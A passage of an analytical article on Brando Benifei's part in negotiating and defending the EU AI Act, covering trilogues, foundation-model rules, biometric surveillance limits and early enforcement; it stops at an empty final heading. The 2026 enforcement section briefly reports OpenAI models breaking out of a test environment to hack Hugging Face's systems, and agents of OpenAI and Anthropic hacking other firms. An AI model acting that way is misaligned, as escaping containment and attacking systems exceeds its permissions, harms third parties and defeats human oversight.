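# Brando Benifei on negotiating and defending the EU AI Act

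## The AI Act and Benifei's part in it up to June 2023

Brando Benifei is an Italian politician who has sat in the European Parliament since 2014 with the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) group. From 2021 he led the Parliament's work on the Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU law that sets duties and bans for AI according to risk. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, later joined him as co-leader, and in 2023 the two negotiated the final text with the member states' governments. Benifei's account matters because he took part in talks that the public could not follow, but he also has an interest in defending the result.

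### How an EU law is made

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, each work out a position, and a proposal becomes law only if both adopt the same text. They usually settle their differences in trilogues, closed meetings between negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, but *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) counts 973 of them between 2019 and 2024. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the governments (Council of the EU, *Ordinary legislative procedure*).

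The Parliament's lead negotiator is the rapporteur, the member in charge of its work on a draft law. A rapporteur has real influence over what to trade and when, but cannot decide the outcome. The chair or a vice-chair of the responsible committee presides over the negotiating team, which also includes "shadow rapporteurs" from the other political groups. The team works from a mandate and, as Del Monte explains, must report back to the committee after each trilogue. Any deal is provisional until the committee and then the plenary, the full Parliament, approve it. Members can in principle still amend it at that stage, though a successful amendment reopens the talks with the Council.

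*Artificial intelligence act*, an early briefing on the proposal, lists Benifei as sole rapporteur, with shadow rapporteurs from five groups: the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the liberals of Renew, the Greens, the conservative ECR and The Left. These people disagreed about a good deal, and when Benifei later writes "we", he is mostly describing what they agreed on.

Trilogues leave little public record. The EU's General Court has remarked on the lack of detailed and uniform minutes, so any reconstruction of the AI Act talks has to rely on the participants' accounts. Benifei's speeches and interviews from 2023 show what he was asking for on a given day, but they were also part of the bargaining, since a negotiator who announces a red line wants the other side to hear it. In interviews after the Act's adoption he could explain his concessions, but by then he was defending the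 outcome.

Benifei's most continuous account is *La costruzione dell'AI Act* (Benifei, 2025), a three-page essay in Italian in the *BioLaw Journal*. It is good evidence of how he now orders the story and which choices he thinks mattered, but weaker evidence of who proposed what, because he gives no references. The drafts and voting records are a better guide to that.

### The proposal of April 2021

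The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021. The central idea was to regulate uses of AI in proportion to the harm they could do. The law firm Allen & Overy's *A proposal for the Regulation of AI offers the first structured approach* (2021) set out three classes of risk: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal. The Commission's pyramid diagram splits the last class in two, giving the four levels that most people now cite.

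The top tier covers practices that the law bans outright, such as social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personality. The next tier, high-risk systems, covers AI in a listed sensitive use or in a regulated product, which must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public guide to the law, lists software that sorts CVs for recruiters as an example. Limited-risk systems carry only a duty of openness, so the provider of a chatbot must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. Everything else, such as a spam filter, counts as minimal risk and has no new obligations.

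### Benifei's account of the road to a mandate

The essay starts with the White Paper of 2020, published a year before the proposal, in which the Commission promised an "ecosystem" of trust and excellence. Benifei reads this as a plan to combine investment and research with legal limits against abuse, discrimination and intrusive surveillance. He contrasts it with both technological laissez-faire and authoritarian state control.

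In the plenary debate of 13 June 2023, Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP, complained that only the ecosystem of trust was left in the proposal. His speech is in the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023).

Voss also matters to the next step in the story. In 2020 the Parliament set up a Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age, known as AIDA, to study the technology's effects and chart a European approach. Benifei was a member, but Voss was the rapporteur, as the title page of the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021) shows. Benifei writes that the final report of 2022 had three central aims:

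- to reduce Europe's technological dependence on actors outside the EU;
- to secure fair conditions for small and medium-sized European firms in the AI market;
- to ban practices incompatible with the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The plenary adopted the report on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The official summary, the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022), describes a roadmap to 2030 that ranges from the single market to green digital infrastructure, and much of it concerns Europe's lag behind the United States and China. It does not present the aims as Benifei does, though the first two are recognisable. The third is harder to find, because on mass surveillance and social scoring the summary has only a call to avoid funding such systems, which falls short of a ban. The summary may omit parts of the report, but Benifei's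 list looks like a selection made with the later law in mind.

Benifei writes that many of "our requests" were already visible in the April 2021 proposal, including the risk-based approach. Those requests cannot have come from AIDA's report, which the committee adopted only on 22 March 2022 (Pingen, 2022, *AIDA Adopts Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*). A more likely source is a text on AI ethics that the Parliament passed in 2020. Its rapporteur, the Spanish Socialist Ibán García del Blanco, recalled it in the June 2023 debate, but Benifei leaves it out of the essay. AIDA's clearer contribution was to prepare the members. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president, said in the same debate that the work would have been impossible for "the unprepared".

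Benifei then describes what he found missing in the Commission's draft. He asks whether the text was clear enough to apply in practice and whether it would close gaps in responsibility where people's rights were at stake. He wanted risk thresholds, explicit bans and clear responsibilities for providers. He was more specific on 30 June 2022, when the committees debated some 3,000 amendments. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*, he called a duty to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before use "a crucial point that is missing in the Commission's proposal".

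To explain the demand for a stronger text, Benifei writes that he listened to people whom opaque welfare algorithms had wrongly flagged as fraudsters, workers whom automated selection had screened out, and associations worried about the quiet spread of surveillance technology. He gives no names, places or dates, so readers cannot check the individual cases. He concludes that the Act had to address documented harms, not only hypothetical scenarios.

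Benifei was already arguing this way in 2023. In July of that year, Vanham and Gordon (2023) reported in *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'* that he had been asked about human extinction. He said such risks existed and should be neither underestimated nor debated too much: "Reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios." He separated present from future risks less firmly in the S&D Group's statement on the day of the June vote, *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*, where he spoke of a response to existing "and also future" risks.

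In the essay, Benifei writes that the majority included groups that wanted simpler rules and economic growth and others that wanted explicit bans and effective protection. They agreed on legal clarity and proportionality. One change to the Act's text shows what these broad terms meant in practice. The Commission had treated every system in a listed use as high-risk, and the Parliament added an exemption for developers who think their system poses no significant risk.

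In CCIA's *AI Act* (2023), the tech industry association welcomed the higher threshold but accused lawmakers of favouring regulation over innovation. Kateřina Konečná, the shadow rapporteur for The Left, attacked the change in plenary, arguing that using AI to decide on access to education, assess job applicants or dismiss workers was always high-risk. She made her support conditional on amendments, but the plenary left the committees' text unchanged, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). The EPP also failed to loosen the deal on biometric surveillance. Benifei's description of a broad and mixed majority is accurate, but the compromise was under strain from both sides until the day of the vote.

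### What the Parliament changed

Benifei writes that "we introduced" binding requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems. But all three were already in the Commission's draft, which the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law register, prints beside the Parliament's version. The Parliament rewrote them and added other requirements.

| Subject | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 |
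|---|---|---|
| Training data | Representative, free of errors and complete | Sufficiently representative, vetted for errors, as complete as possible for the purpose |
| Documentation | The same minimum content for every provider | Small firms may use an equivalent format if the national authority approves |
| Human oversight | Users apply the measures that the provider indicates | Deployers must also assign competent, trained staff with enough resources |
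| Automatic logs | An "appropriate" storage period | At least six months |
| AI at work | No duty to consult staff | Deployers consult workers' representatives and inform employees beforehand |
| Fundamental rights | No separate impact assessment | Deployers assess the impact before first use |

The Parliament's data requirements are in one respect softer than the Commission's. The Commission wanted datasets to be free of errors, which was probably impossible because no large dataset is, so the Parliament substituted a standard that a careful developer could meet. The Parliament also required measures to detect, prevent and mitigate bias, while the Commission had asked only that data be examined for it.

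The more original additions apply to deployers, the firms and public bodies that use a system somebody else has built. Under the new impact assessment, a deployer would have to set out who was likely to be affected, the foreseeable effect on their rights, and the specific risks to marginalised or vulnerable people. Only systems in critical infrastructure were exempt. These duties address the gap Benifei had identified in June 2022, and on this point his claim to have strengthened the law is well founded.

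The Parliament also lengthened the list of high-risk uses. According to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its summary of the adopted position, the list includes systems that monitor students during exams, decide who is eligible for health or life insurance, or seek to influence voters, as well as the recommender systems of major social media platforms. People would gain a right to complain to a national authority and, for high-risk systems that significantly affect them, a right to an explanation. The Parliament wanted the AI Office, which was to support and coordinate enforcement, to be an independent EU body, but Benifei concedes in the essay that the final compromise put it inside the Commission. The position also contained rules for foundation models and a broad ban on biometric surveillance.

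For small firms, Benifei lists simplified obligations, guidance for start-ups and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under an authority's supervision before release. Sandboxes were already part of the Commission's plan. The provision on equivalent documentation was new, as was an article on unfair contracts, which he does not mention. Under that article, an unfair term would not bind a small firm or start-up if a company had imposed it when supplying components or services for a high-risk system. The supplier would have to prove that it had not imposed the term unilaterally. Voss still thought compliance was too expensive for small firms and asked for more exemptions.

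### The vote of June 2023 and what Benifei expected next

The Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees approved the text on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. On 14 June the plenary adopted it by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The full Parliament's amendments gave Benifei and Tudorache their mandate for the trilogues.

Reactions outside Parliament were mixed, and less hostile than the debate might suggest. In *'A text we can work with'* (2023), the industry federation DIGITALEUROPE saw room for improvement but accepted the text as a basis for the talks. In *European Parliament on AI Act* (Social Europe, 2023), Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska of the campaign network European Digital Rights called the position in many ways a win for fundamental rights. They objected that it did little for migrants, with no ban on using AI to facilitate illegal pushbacks at the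 border, and regretted that the right to an explanation covered only high-risk systems.

Three days after the vote, Benifei gave an interview to the radio station Euradio, published as *Plénière au Parlement* (L'Hostis, 2023). The interview is useful because it records his forecasts before he had an outcome to justify. He expected tough negotiations, above all on the bans, where he counted on a strong majority in the Parliament and saw the governments as divided. Since the rules would not apply before the 2024 European elections, he hoped that companies would adopt some of them early under the AI Pact, a voluntary Commission scheme.

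He was less worried about transparency for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound. He said the governments had not dealt with the Parliament's proposals because they had finalised their own text in December 2022, before the subject became so prominent. Many of them seemed supportive, but he said the stakes were huge and he could not rule out "a strong lobbying by various interests" that might change their minds.

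## Negotiating the rules for foundation models

In June 2023 Benifei warned that lobbying might turn governments against the rules for generative AI. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models behind generative AI, and the whole AI Act was in doubt for some weeks.

### A law built around uses

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified an AI system by its intended purpose and placed most of the duties on the company that sold it for that purpose. This suits a product with one use, but a foundation model is trained on broad data and can do many tasks, so it has no single purpose to classify. The same model can draft a birthday greeting or be built into software that ranks job candidates, and its developer may never learn how each customer uses it. Under the 2021 text, the maker of the ranking software would have been responsible for a model whose training it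 knew little about.

In June 2023, the Parliament proposed regulating the model itself. Every developer of a foundation model would have to assess and mitigate foreseeable risks, document the model for companies that build products on it, and register it in an EU database before release. Developers of generative AI would also have to label AI-made content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. According to Agence Europe, Benifei wanted these rules to apply sooner than the rest of the Act, and called this "a personal opinion".

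Looking back in his 2025 essay, Benifei says the rules were needed because tools such as GPT-4 and the image generator Midjourney were already widely used, often with little disclosure about how they were trained. He adds that these tools could mislead people, reproduce discriminatory bias or feed disinformation campaigns.

### The open issues in September 2023

According to a law-firm summary, Akin's *Differing Views on Prohibiting Biometric Surveillance in the EU AI Act* (2023), Benifei said on 21 September that the two largest open issues were biometric surveillance and generative AI's use of copyrighted material. Reuters interviewed him that day for *EU lawmaker Benifei urges the bloc's countries to compromise on AI rules* (2023). The article calls the same two issues the "thorniest", but in the reporters' own words, so the attribution to Benifei depends on Akin's summary. His quoted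 remarks were more general. He urged governments to be more flexible, expected a deal, and called the regulation a "stress test" for European unity on technology.

The Parliament wanted the AI Act to cover the copyrighted works that companies such as OpenAI use, while the governments thought existing copyright law was enough. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal on the Parliament's negotiating team, told Reuters she agreed with the governments on this point.

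Foundation models as such were not on the September list. At the trilogue on 24 October, negotiators seemed close to agreeing on a tiered approach to them, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023). Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* explains that the approach came from Spain, which then held the Council presidency and wanted stricter rules only for "high-impact" models. The Parliament's mandate had not made this distinction.

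### The crisis of November 2023

At a technical meeting on Friday 10 November, several large member states asked to withdraw the proposed rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives left. They reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), which dates the meeting a day earlier than other accounts.

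Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, described the walkout in *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. He recalls that when he left the room, he would have given the law "maybe 0% or 10%" chance of passing. By the following Wednesday, he put the chance back at 50%. His account suggests that advisers took part in the walkout, but it does not show whether Benifei or Tudorache was there.

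On 15 November, while the talks were blocked, Benifei said publicly that the negotiators could leave foundation models out of the text and hand them to a future AI body and to implementing acts, the detailed rules that the Commission adopts after a law has passed. He added that "delegating is not the desired scenario". According to IAPP, he also suggested that the AI Office might work out some details later. His 2025 essay doesn't mention that he raised this fallback.

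Three days later, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. Its central proposal, quoted by Silicon UK, was "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that developers would publish a data sheet for each model, with its intended uses and the results of bias studies, and that a European body would draw up guidelines. Sanctions would not apply at first, and would follow only after repeated breaches of the code.

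The three governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems, not in the technology itself. The Commission's original proposal followed the same reasoning. It has considerable merit, because the harm a model does depends heavily on its use, and rules about a particular technique can quickly become outdated.

France and Germany also argued that the Act would hurt young European developers such as Mistral, a start-up in Paris. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, pointed to Germany's support for Aleph Alpha, a domestic developer with funding from SAP and Bosch. The creative industries lobbied on the other side because they wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training data.

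The Parliament's first reply came from Voss, who was usually closer to industry than Benifei. He wrote that the proposal was unacceptable and that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which the Parliament was asking for.

Benifei gave his fullest answer only after the deal, in a March 2024 interview with the Italian outlet Eunews (Baccini, 2024). He argues that the rules protect both the public and the companies that build on foundation models, and that these companies "need certainty about the safety and operation of these more powerful models".

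The best objection to regulating uses alone is that a small firm building a recruitment tool on somebody else's model must meet the high-risk requirements, but cannot inspect the model's training data or test its safety as the developer can. The three countries' data sheets would have given the firm some of this information. But under their plan the firm would have had little recourse if a sheet was poor, since a first breach of the code carried no penalty.

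The Commission had offered a compromise text that avoided the term "foundation model" but required the makers of particularly powerful "general-purpose AI models" to document them and accept official monitoring. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that another technical meeting on 27 November still brought no progress on the issue. The same day, Meyer wrote that the Commission's text was weak compared with the Parliament's demands and that the law would probably slip into 2024.

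By early on 7 December, in the trilogue that had begun the day before, the negotiators had reached provisional terms on foundation models. According to a document seen by Reuters and cited in IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, the Commission would keep a list of models that pose a "systemic risk", and all providers of general-purpose AI would publish detailed summaries of their training content.

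### The rules in the final Act

The Act as adopted in 2024 sets basic duties for all general-purpose AI models and further duties for the most capable ones.

Under Article 53, every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities and tell downstream companies what the model can and cannot do. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, authors and publishers can opt their works out of automated text and data mining, and the policy must provide for identifying and respecting those opt-outs.

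Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in the higher class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A provider that crosses the threshold must notify the Commission but may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Under Article 55, providers of models in this class must test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

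The AI Act exempts providers from supplying documentation to authorities and downstream companies if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Governments, autumn 2023 | Act of 2024 |
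|---|---|---|---|
| Where the duties stand | In the Act | France, Germany and Italy: in a code of conduct | In the Act, with a code of practice as one way to comply |
| Risk mitigation | All foundation models | France, Germany and Italy: no rules for models in the Act | Models with systemic risk |
| Copyright | Generative AI: summary of protected training material | Existing copyright law is enough | All models: summary of training content and a compliance policy |
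| Sanctions | Fines | France, Germany and Italy: only after repeated breaches | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Parliament won on the main issue, which was keeping binding duties in the law. But it conceded much of their scope, so most developers no longer have to assess and mitigate the risks of their models.

Benifei gives the Parliament too much credit here. He writes that it added stricter measures for systemic models and protected open-source developers from disproportionate burdens. But the tiers came from the Spanish presidency, and the Parliament's June 2023 text expressly applied its duties to foundation models under open-source licences too. The Parliament's negotiators may have helped shape both provisions in the trilogues, but neither was in their mandate.

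The Parliament got more on copyright than it had asked for. Providers of every general-purpose model must now summarise all their training content, whether or not it is protected by copyright. The governments could still say that the Act did not change copyright law, because it creates no new right to payment.

In 2024 Benifei told the consultancy Publyon that he saw no need yet for new copyright legislation. He added that "the devil lies in the details", mentioning the training summaries, and said the EU might have to revise the rules if they failed to protect creators.

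### Mistral's lobbying and the Microsoft deal

Mistral had presented itself as Europe's independent challenger, but in February 2024, about two and a half months after the political agreement, it announced a partnership with Microsoft. When Eunews raised the deal in March, Benifei said that Mistral had asked the negotiators to relax the rules to help new European developers, and that "perhaps there were other interests behind this kind of pressure". He called the pressure legitimate but very strong.

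Mistral's lobbying is well documented. Meyer reported during the talks that it was led by Cédric O, a co-founder of the company who had been President Macron's digital minister until 2022. The "other interests" are Benifei's suspicion. He offers no evidence that Microsoft influenced what Mistral asked for, and the order of events does not prove it. In the English version of the interview, he also says that Mistral lobbied "while there was an agreement in place", but it is unclear whether he means an agreement with Microsoft or one among the negotiators. If he means Microsoft, this is a serious factual claim that needs support. Mistral also had an obvious motive of its own, because it would have had to comply with the rules.

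Benifei's claim that the pressure "had no effect" is too strong. He is right in that lobbying did not remove the binding rules. But the final text places lighter obligations on most developers than the Parliament's position did, and even lighter ones on those that publish their models openly, as Mistral had done with its first models. Some of these changes were already under discussion in October, before the crisis, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying achieved.

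### The AI Office and the code of practice

The AI Office is responsible for enforcing these rules. In 2025 Benifei called it "a first step" towards truly integrated governance, even though it remained part of the Commission. The arrangement gives one European authority responsibility for these models, which national regulators would have struggled to supervise separately. But it also leaves enforcement to the Commission, which has other political aims, including growing Europe's AI industry.

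The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, a voluntary document that sets out how providers can meet their duties. The code loosely resembled what France, Germany and Italy had proposed, but with legal obligations behind it.

In spring 2025, seven members who had been rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs for the Act criticised the third draft in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They objected that assessing and mitigating risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

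Benifei commented on the final code that summer with Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal and his co-chair on the Parliament's AI working group. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that they welcomed it as a "compromise" and a necessary first layer of protection, but worried about how it would be implemented. It was still uncertain whether the major providers would sign.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before most of the Act was due to apply, so Benifei got the early start he had wanted in 2023. But the Commission could not yet enforce them, and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, the AI Office relied mainly on informal talks with companies about compliance in that first year.

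### First enforcement in 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Shortly before these powers took effect, two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

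According to the Chinese business report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post" and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Brussels news outlet Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts can be true if the notice came after the blog post, in which case his complaint is about the delay.

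On 24 August the AI Office for the first time formally asked providers of general-purpose models for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the recipients. A guest on the October 2026 podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) cited press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the companies asked about their compliance.

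More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Many developers had published only cursory training summaries or none at all, so Benifei was right to warn about the details. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

By October the AI Office was looking into incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other firms. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases. Some of the reported incidents happened during testing, and the Act's duties for providers apply mainly when they place a model on the EU market. Voss, who had defended binding rules in 2023, was by then publicly criticising the Commission for enforcing them too weakly.

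## Negotiating the limits on biometric surveillance

By the morning of 7 December 2023 the negotiators had provisional terms on foundation models, but they still disagreed about what police could do with facial recognition and similar tools. They didn't settle that until late the next day. The Parliament did not get the total ban on live facial recognition that Benifei had championed for more than a year.

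### Five practices and four positions

The dispute covered five uses of AI. In real-time identification, software checks the faces of people passing a camera against a list of wanted persons while they are still there. Police can also run the check later on stored footage, which the Act calls "post" remote biometric identification. Biometric categorisation sorts people into groups, for example by inferring their religion from their appearance. Emotion recognition infers a state of mind from a face or a voice. Predictive policing estimates how likely someone is to commit a crime and does not have to involve biometric data.

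| Practice | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Council, December 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time identification in public spaces | Ban for police, except to find victims, stop imminent attacks or identify serious offenders | Total ban | Ban for police, with similar exceptions | Ban for police, with three exceptions |
| Identification from recordings | High-risk | Ban, except to prosecute serious crimes with judicial authorisation | High-risk, with notice to the authorities | High-risk; police need authorisation to search for a suspect or convict |
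| Categorisation by sensitive traits | No ban | Ban | Ban, unless the trait has a direct link to a specific crime or threat | Ban, with an exemption for law enforcement |
| Emotion recognition | No ban; high-risk in policing and border control | Ban at work, in education, at borders and in policing | Ban at work and in education | Ban at work and in education |
| Predictive policing | High-risk | Ban on systems using profiles, location or past offences | Ban on investigating someone solely because of a prediction | Ban on predicting a person's offending solely from profiling or personality |

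*EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) describes the Parliament's position on the first three practices. The Council's demands come from a text it presented during the final trilogue, which Henning published in *The Member States' Wish List*. According to heise online's *AI Regulation*, the governments had once also sought to let police use facial recognition on anyone who refused to give their identity, or could not prove it, during a check.

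The Council got what it asked for on emotion recognition, including an exemption for medical and safety uses. Benifei told Eunews in March 2024 that the workplace ban was a product of parliamentary work. That is fair, since the Commission had proposed no such ban, but the Parliament had also wanted to bar police and border guards from using the technology, as Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues* records.

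The Parliament did better on predictive policing. The Council would have let police score people as long as nobody opened an investigation based on the score alone, but the final ban covers the scoring itself. The ban does not cover software that predicts where crimes will happen or software that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime.

It is less clear whether the Parliament won on categorisation. Early reports suggested that it had, but the adopted text exempts "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The sentence is awkwardly worded, and how much police work it exempts will depend on how courts interpret it. The final list of sensitive traits also omits gender and citizenship status, which the Parliament had included.

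### The case for a ban and the case for exceptions

In his 2025 essay, Benifei defends the ban on the grounds that these tools amplify existing prejudice and discourage people from taking part in democratic life. The first argument depends partly on the software's accuracy. If a system makes more mistakes with members of a minority, police will stop more innocent people from that group, and a more accurate system would reduce that harm. The second argument is stronger because it applies even to an accurate system. Someone who fears that the police will recognise them at a demonstration may still stay at home.

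The governments wanted live identification for a small number of serious situations. Their case is strongest in an abduction, when a quick match might save a life and officers cannot watch every camera in a city. Some also wanted to use the technology more broadly. In May 2023 Matteo Piantedosi, Italy's interior minister, argued for facial recognition in cities and stations. Biometric Update's *Italy considers new biometric surveillance pilots amidst oppositions concerns* reports that he wanted to balance safety against privacy and was discussing this with the national data protection authority. He said pilots at train stations in three cities had produced positive results but conceded that they had not solved the problem. Days earlier Benifei had written and co-signed a paper taking the opposing position.

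### What Benifei promised

In November 2022 Benifei and nine other members of the Parliament hosted an event with campaigners from Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of 76 organisations. The event ended with "several commitments" not to accept a trilogue deal without a ban on biometric mass surveillance, according to *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*, a press release by Patrick Breyer, the German member who moderated. The release does not identify who made the commitments.

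Benifei promised only to do his best to "have a complete ban in the Parliament", knowing that the Council had a very different stance. He kept that promise when the plenary adopted the ban in June 2023. He also criticised the Commission's draft for leaving out private spaces and identification from recordings, and for making exceptions for some criminal investigations. All of these gaps remain in some form in the final Act.

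Campaigners kept up the pressure during the trilogues. In Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), an open letter of 23 October, twelve organisations told Benifei and Tudorache that a deal at the expense of fundamental rights protections would make two and a half years of work worthless.

On 15 November, Benifei said the Parliament would not compromise on fundamental rights and privacy, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights*. The same day, he suggested that the rules on foundation models could wait, so the governments could tell that the Parliament was more flexible on those rules than it claimed to be on rights and privacy.

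Three weeks later, Benifei had softened his position. He spoke by video link to a Eunews event minutes before the final trilogue began on 6 December, and Baccini reported in *22 hours not enough* (2023) that he now spoke of "some openings" to the Council's requests for exceptions. In return he wanted independent supervision, because the state should not check its own compliance. By then he was publicly negotiating the conditions for exceptions, and the total ban was effectively gone.

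### The trilogue of 6 to 8 December 2023

The meeting started at about half past three on Wednesday afternoon. After 22 hours, early on Thursday afternoon, Thierry Breton, the Commissioner for the Internal Market, announced that the negotiators would break until nine on Friday morning.

Police powers were the main obstacle. Baccini describes pressure on the Parliament's team to accept almost all of the Council's position, including biometric profiling by race, politics or religion when it was linked to a specific threat.

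The Parliament's side was divided. Henning, drawing on reporting by Euractiv, writes that Tudorache seemed to support the Council's demands, at least for a time. So did Iratxe García Pérez, the Spanish leader of Benifei's S&D group, whose party governed Spain and wanted to reach a deal during the country's Council presidency. Benifei opposed the demands. Henning's account is secondhand, but Henning has no stake in Benifei's reputation, and the account supports his later description of himself as a defender of the bans.

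The Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands. When talks resumed on Friday, they presented their demands on facial scanning and the Council made a counteroffer, according to PYMNTS. The two sides reached a deal that night, after more than 30 hours of negotiation in total. European Sources Online dates the agreement to 9 December.

Experts from the three institutions still had to write the detailed text. The Parliament gained further limits between the Council's December paper and the adopted Act, though the two texts do not show who proposed each change or exactly when. Under the Act, police who start an urgent search must ask for authorisation within 24 hours instead of 48, and they can no longer postpone assessing the search's impact on fundamental rights. The exception for criminal investigations covers only suspects, and police must notify the data protection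 authority of each use.

Other changes loosened the limits. The Council's paper had required a judicial authority to approve each use, but the Act also accepts approval from an independent administrative authority. The Act also extended the exception for victims to any missing person and dropped a paragraph that would have let the Commission open inquiries into how countries used the technology.

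### Benifei's defence and the text of Article 5

Benifei defended the outcome in Baccini's March 2024 interview, published two days after the Parliament approved the Act. He called it "objectively" a victory but admitted that it was not the total ban the Parliament had voted for. He said the final text was much stricter than the Commission's, close to the Parliament's and very far from what the Council wanted.

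Benifei is right about the Commission, which had proposed banning one of the five practices. The Act bans four, at least in part. His comparison with the Council is much weaker. On live identification, the Act keeps the three kinds of exception in the Council's December paper and mostly tightens the procedure around them. That paper already reflected months of bargaining, so the Act is further from the governments' original demands, but "very far" still overstates the distance.

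Benifei said that police could use the exceptions only by decision of a magistrate. Article 5, the list of banned practices, also allows an independent administrative authority to decide, if its decision is binding, according to the 2024 text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. (A 2026 amendment added apps that generate fake nude images to the list.) In an urgent case, police may start without a decision and request one within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results.

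He added that the exceptions would operate under the supervision of the data protection authority, with immediate notification. Police must notify that authority of each use, but Article 5 sets no deadline and gives the authority no veto. His 6 December demand that somebody outside the police approve the search was largely met, though approval can come a day late.

Benifei's claim about prevention is wrong. He told Eunews that police could never use live biometric identification "preemptively" or to look for potential terrorists. He said an attack must already have happened, or there must be "certainty and imminence". But Article 5 expressly permits live identification for the "prevention" of certain threats. A general threat to life must be imminent, but a terrorist threat need only be "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable". A foreseeable attack may be neither certain nor imminent.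 Benifei argued that the wording follows the Court of Justice's narrow reading of a terrorist threat. That reading may restrain national courts, but the text still does not require a terrorist threat to be imminent.

If a seven-year-old disappeared at a railway station, police could compare the child's photograph with faces on the station's live cameras, because searching for a missing person is a permitted purpose. The country must have passed a law allowing this, and police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights. The authorisation must limit the search to a specific period, place and set of people sought. In practice, officers would probably use the urgent procedure, which lets them start immediately, apply for authorisation within 24 hours and register the system in the EU database afterwards. The software has to scan everyone's face, but police may use it only to confirm the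 child's identity.

Suppose police want to scan the crowd at a football final for possible terrorists. If they have nobody in particular in mind and hope the software will pick out suspicious people, Article 5 forbids the scan, because police may use live identification only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". Benifei's reassurance holds in this case. But if intelligence suggests that a known man is planning an attack some time that month, the threat is foreseeable and the police have a target, so an authority could approve the search well before an attack is imminent. Article 5 doesn't specify how many targets one authorisation may cover, which leaves much to the authority's judgement.

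The adopted text published by the Council of the EU also leaves a way around these conditions by exempting AI systems used exclusively for national security, whoever uses them. The twelve organisations had objected to such an exemption in October 2023, and Benifei did not mention the exemption when Eunews asked him about terrorist threats.

### The campaigners' verdict

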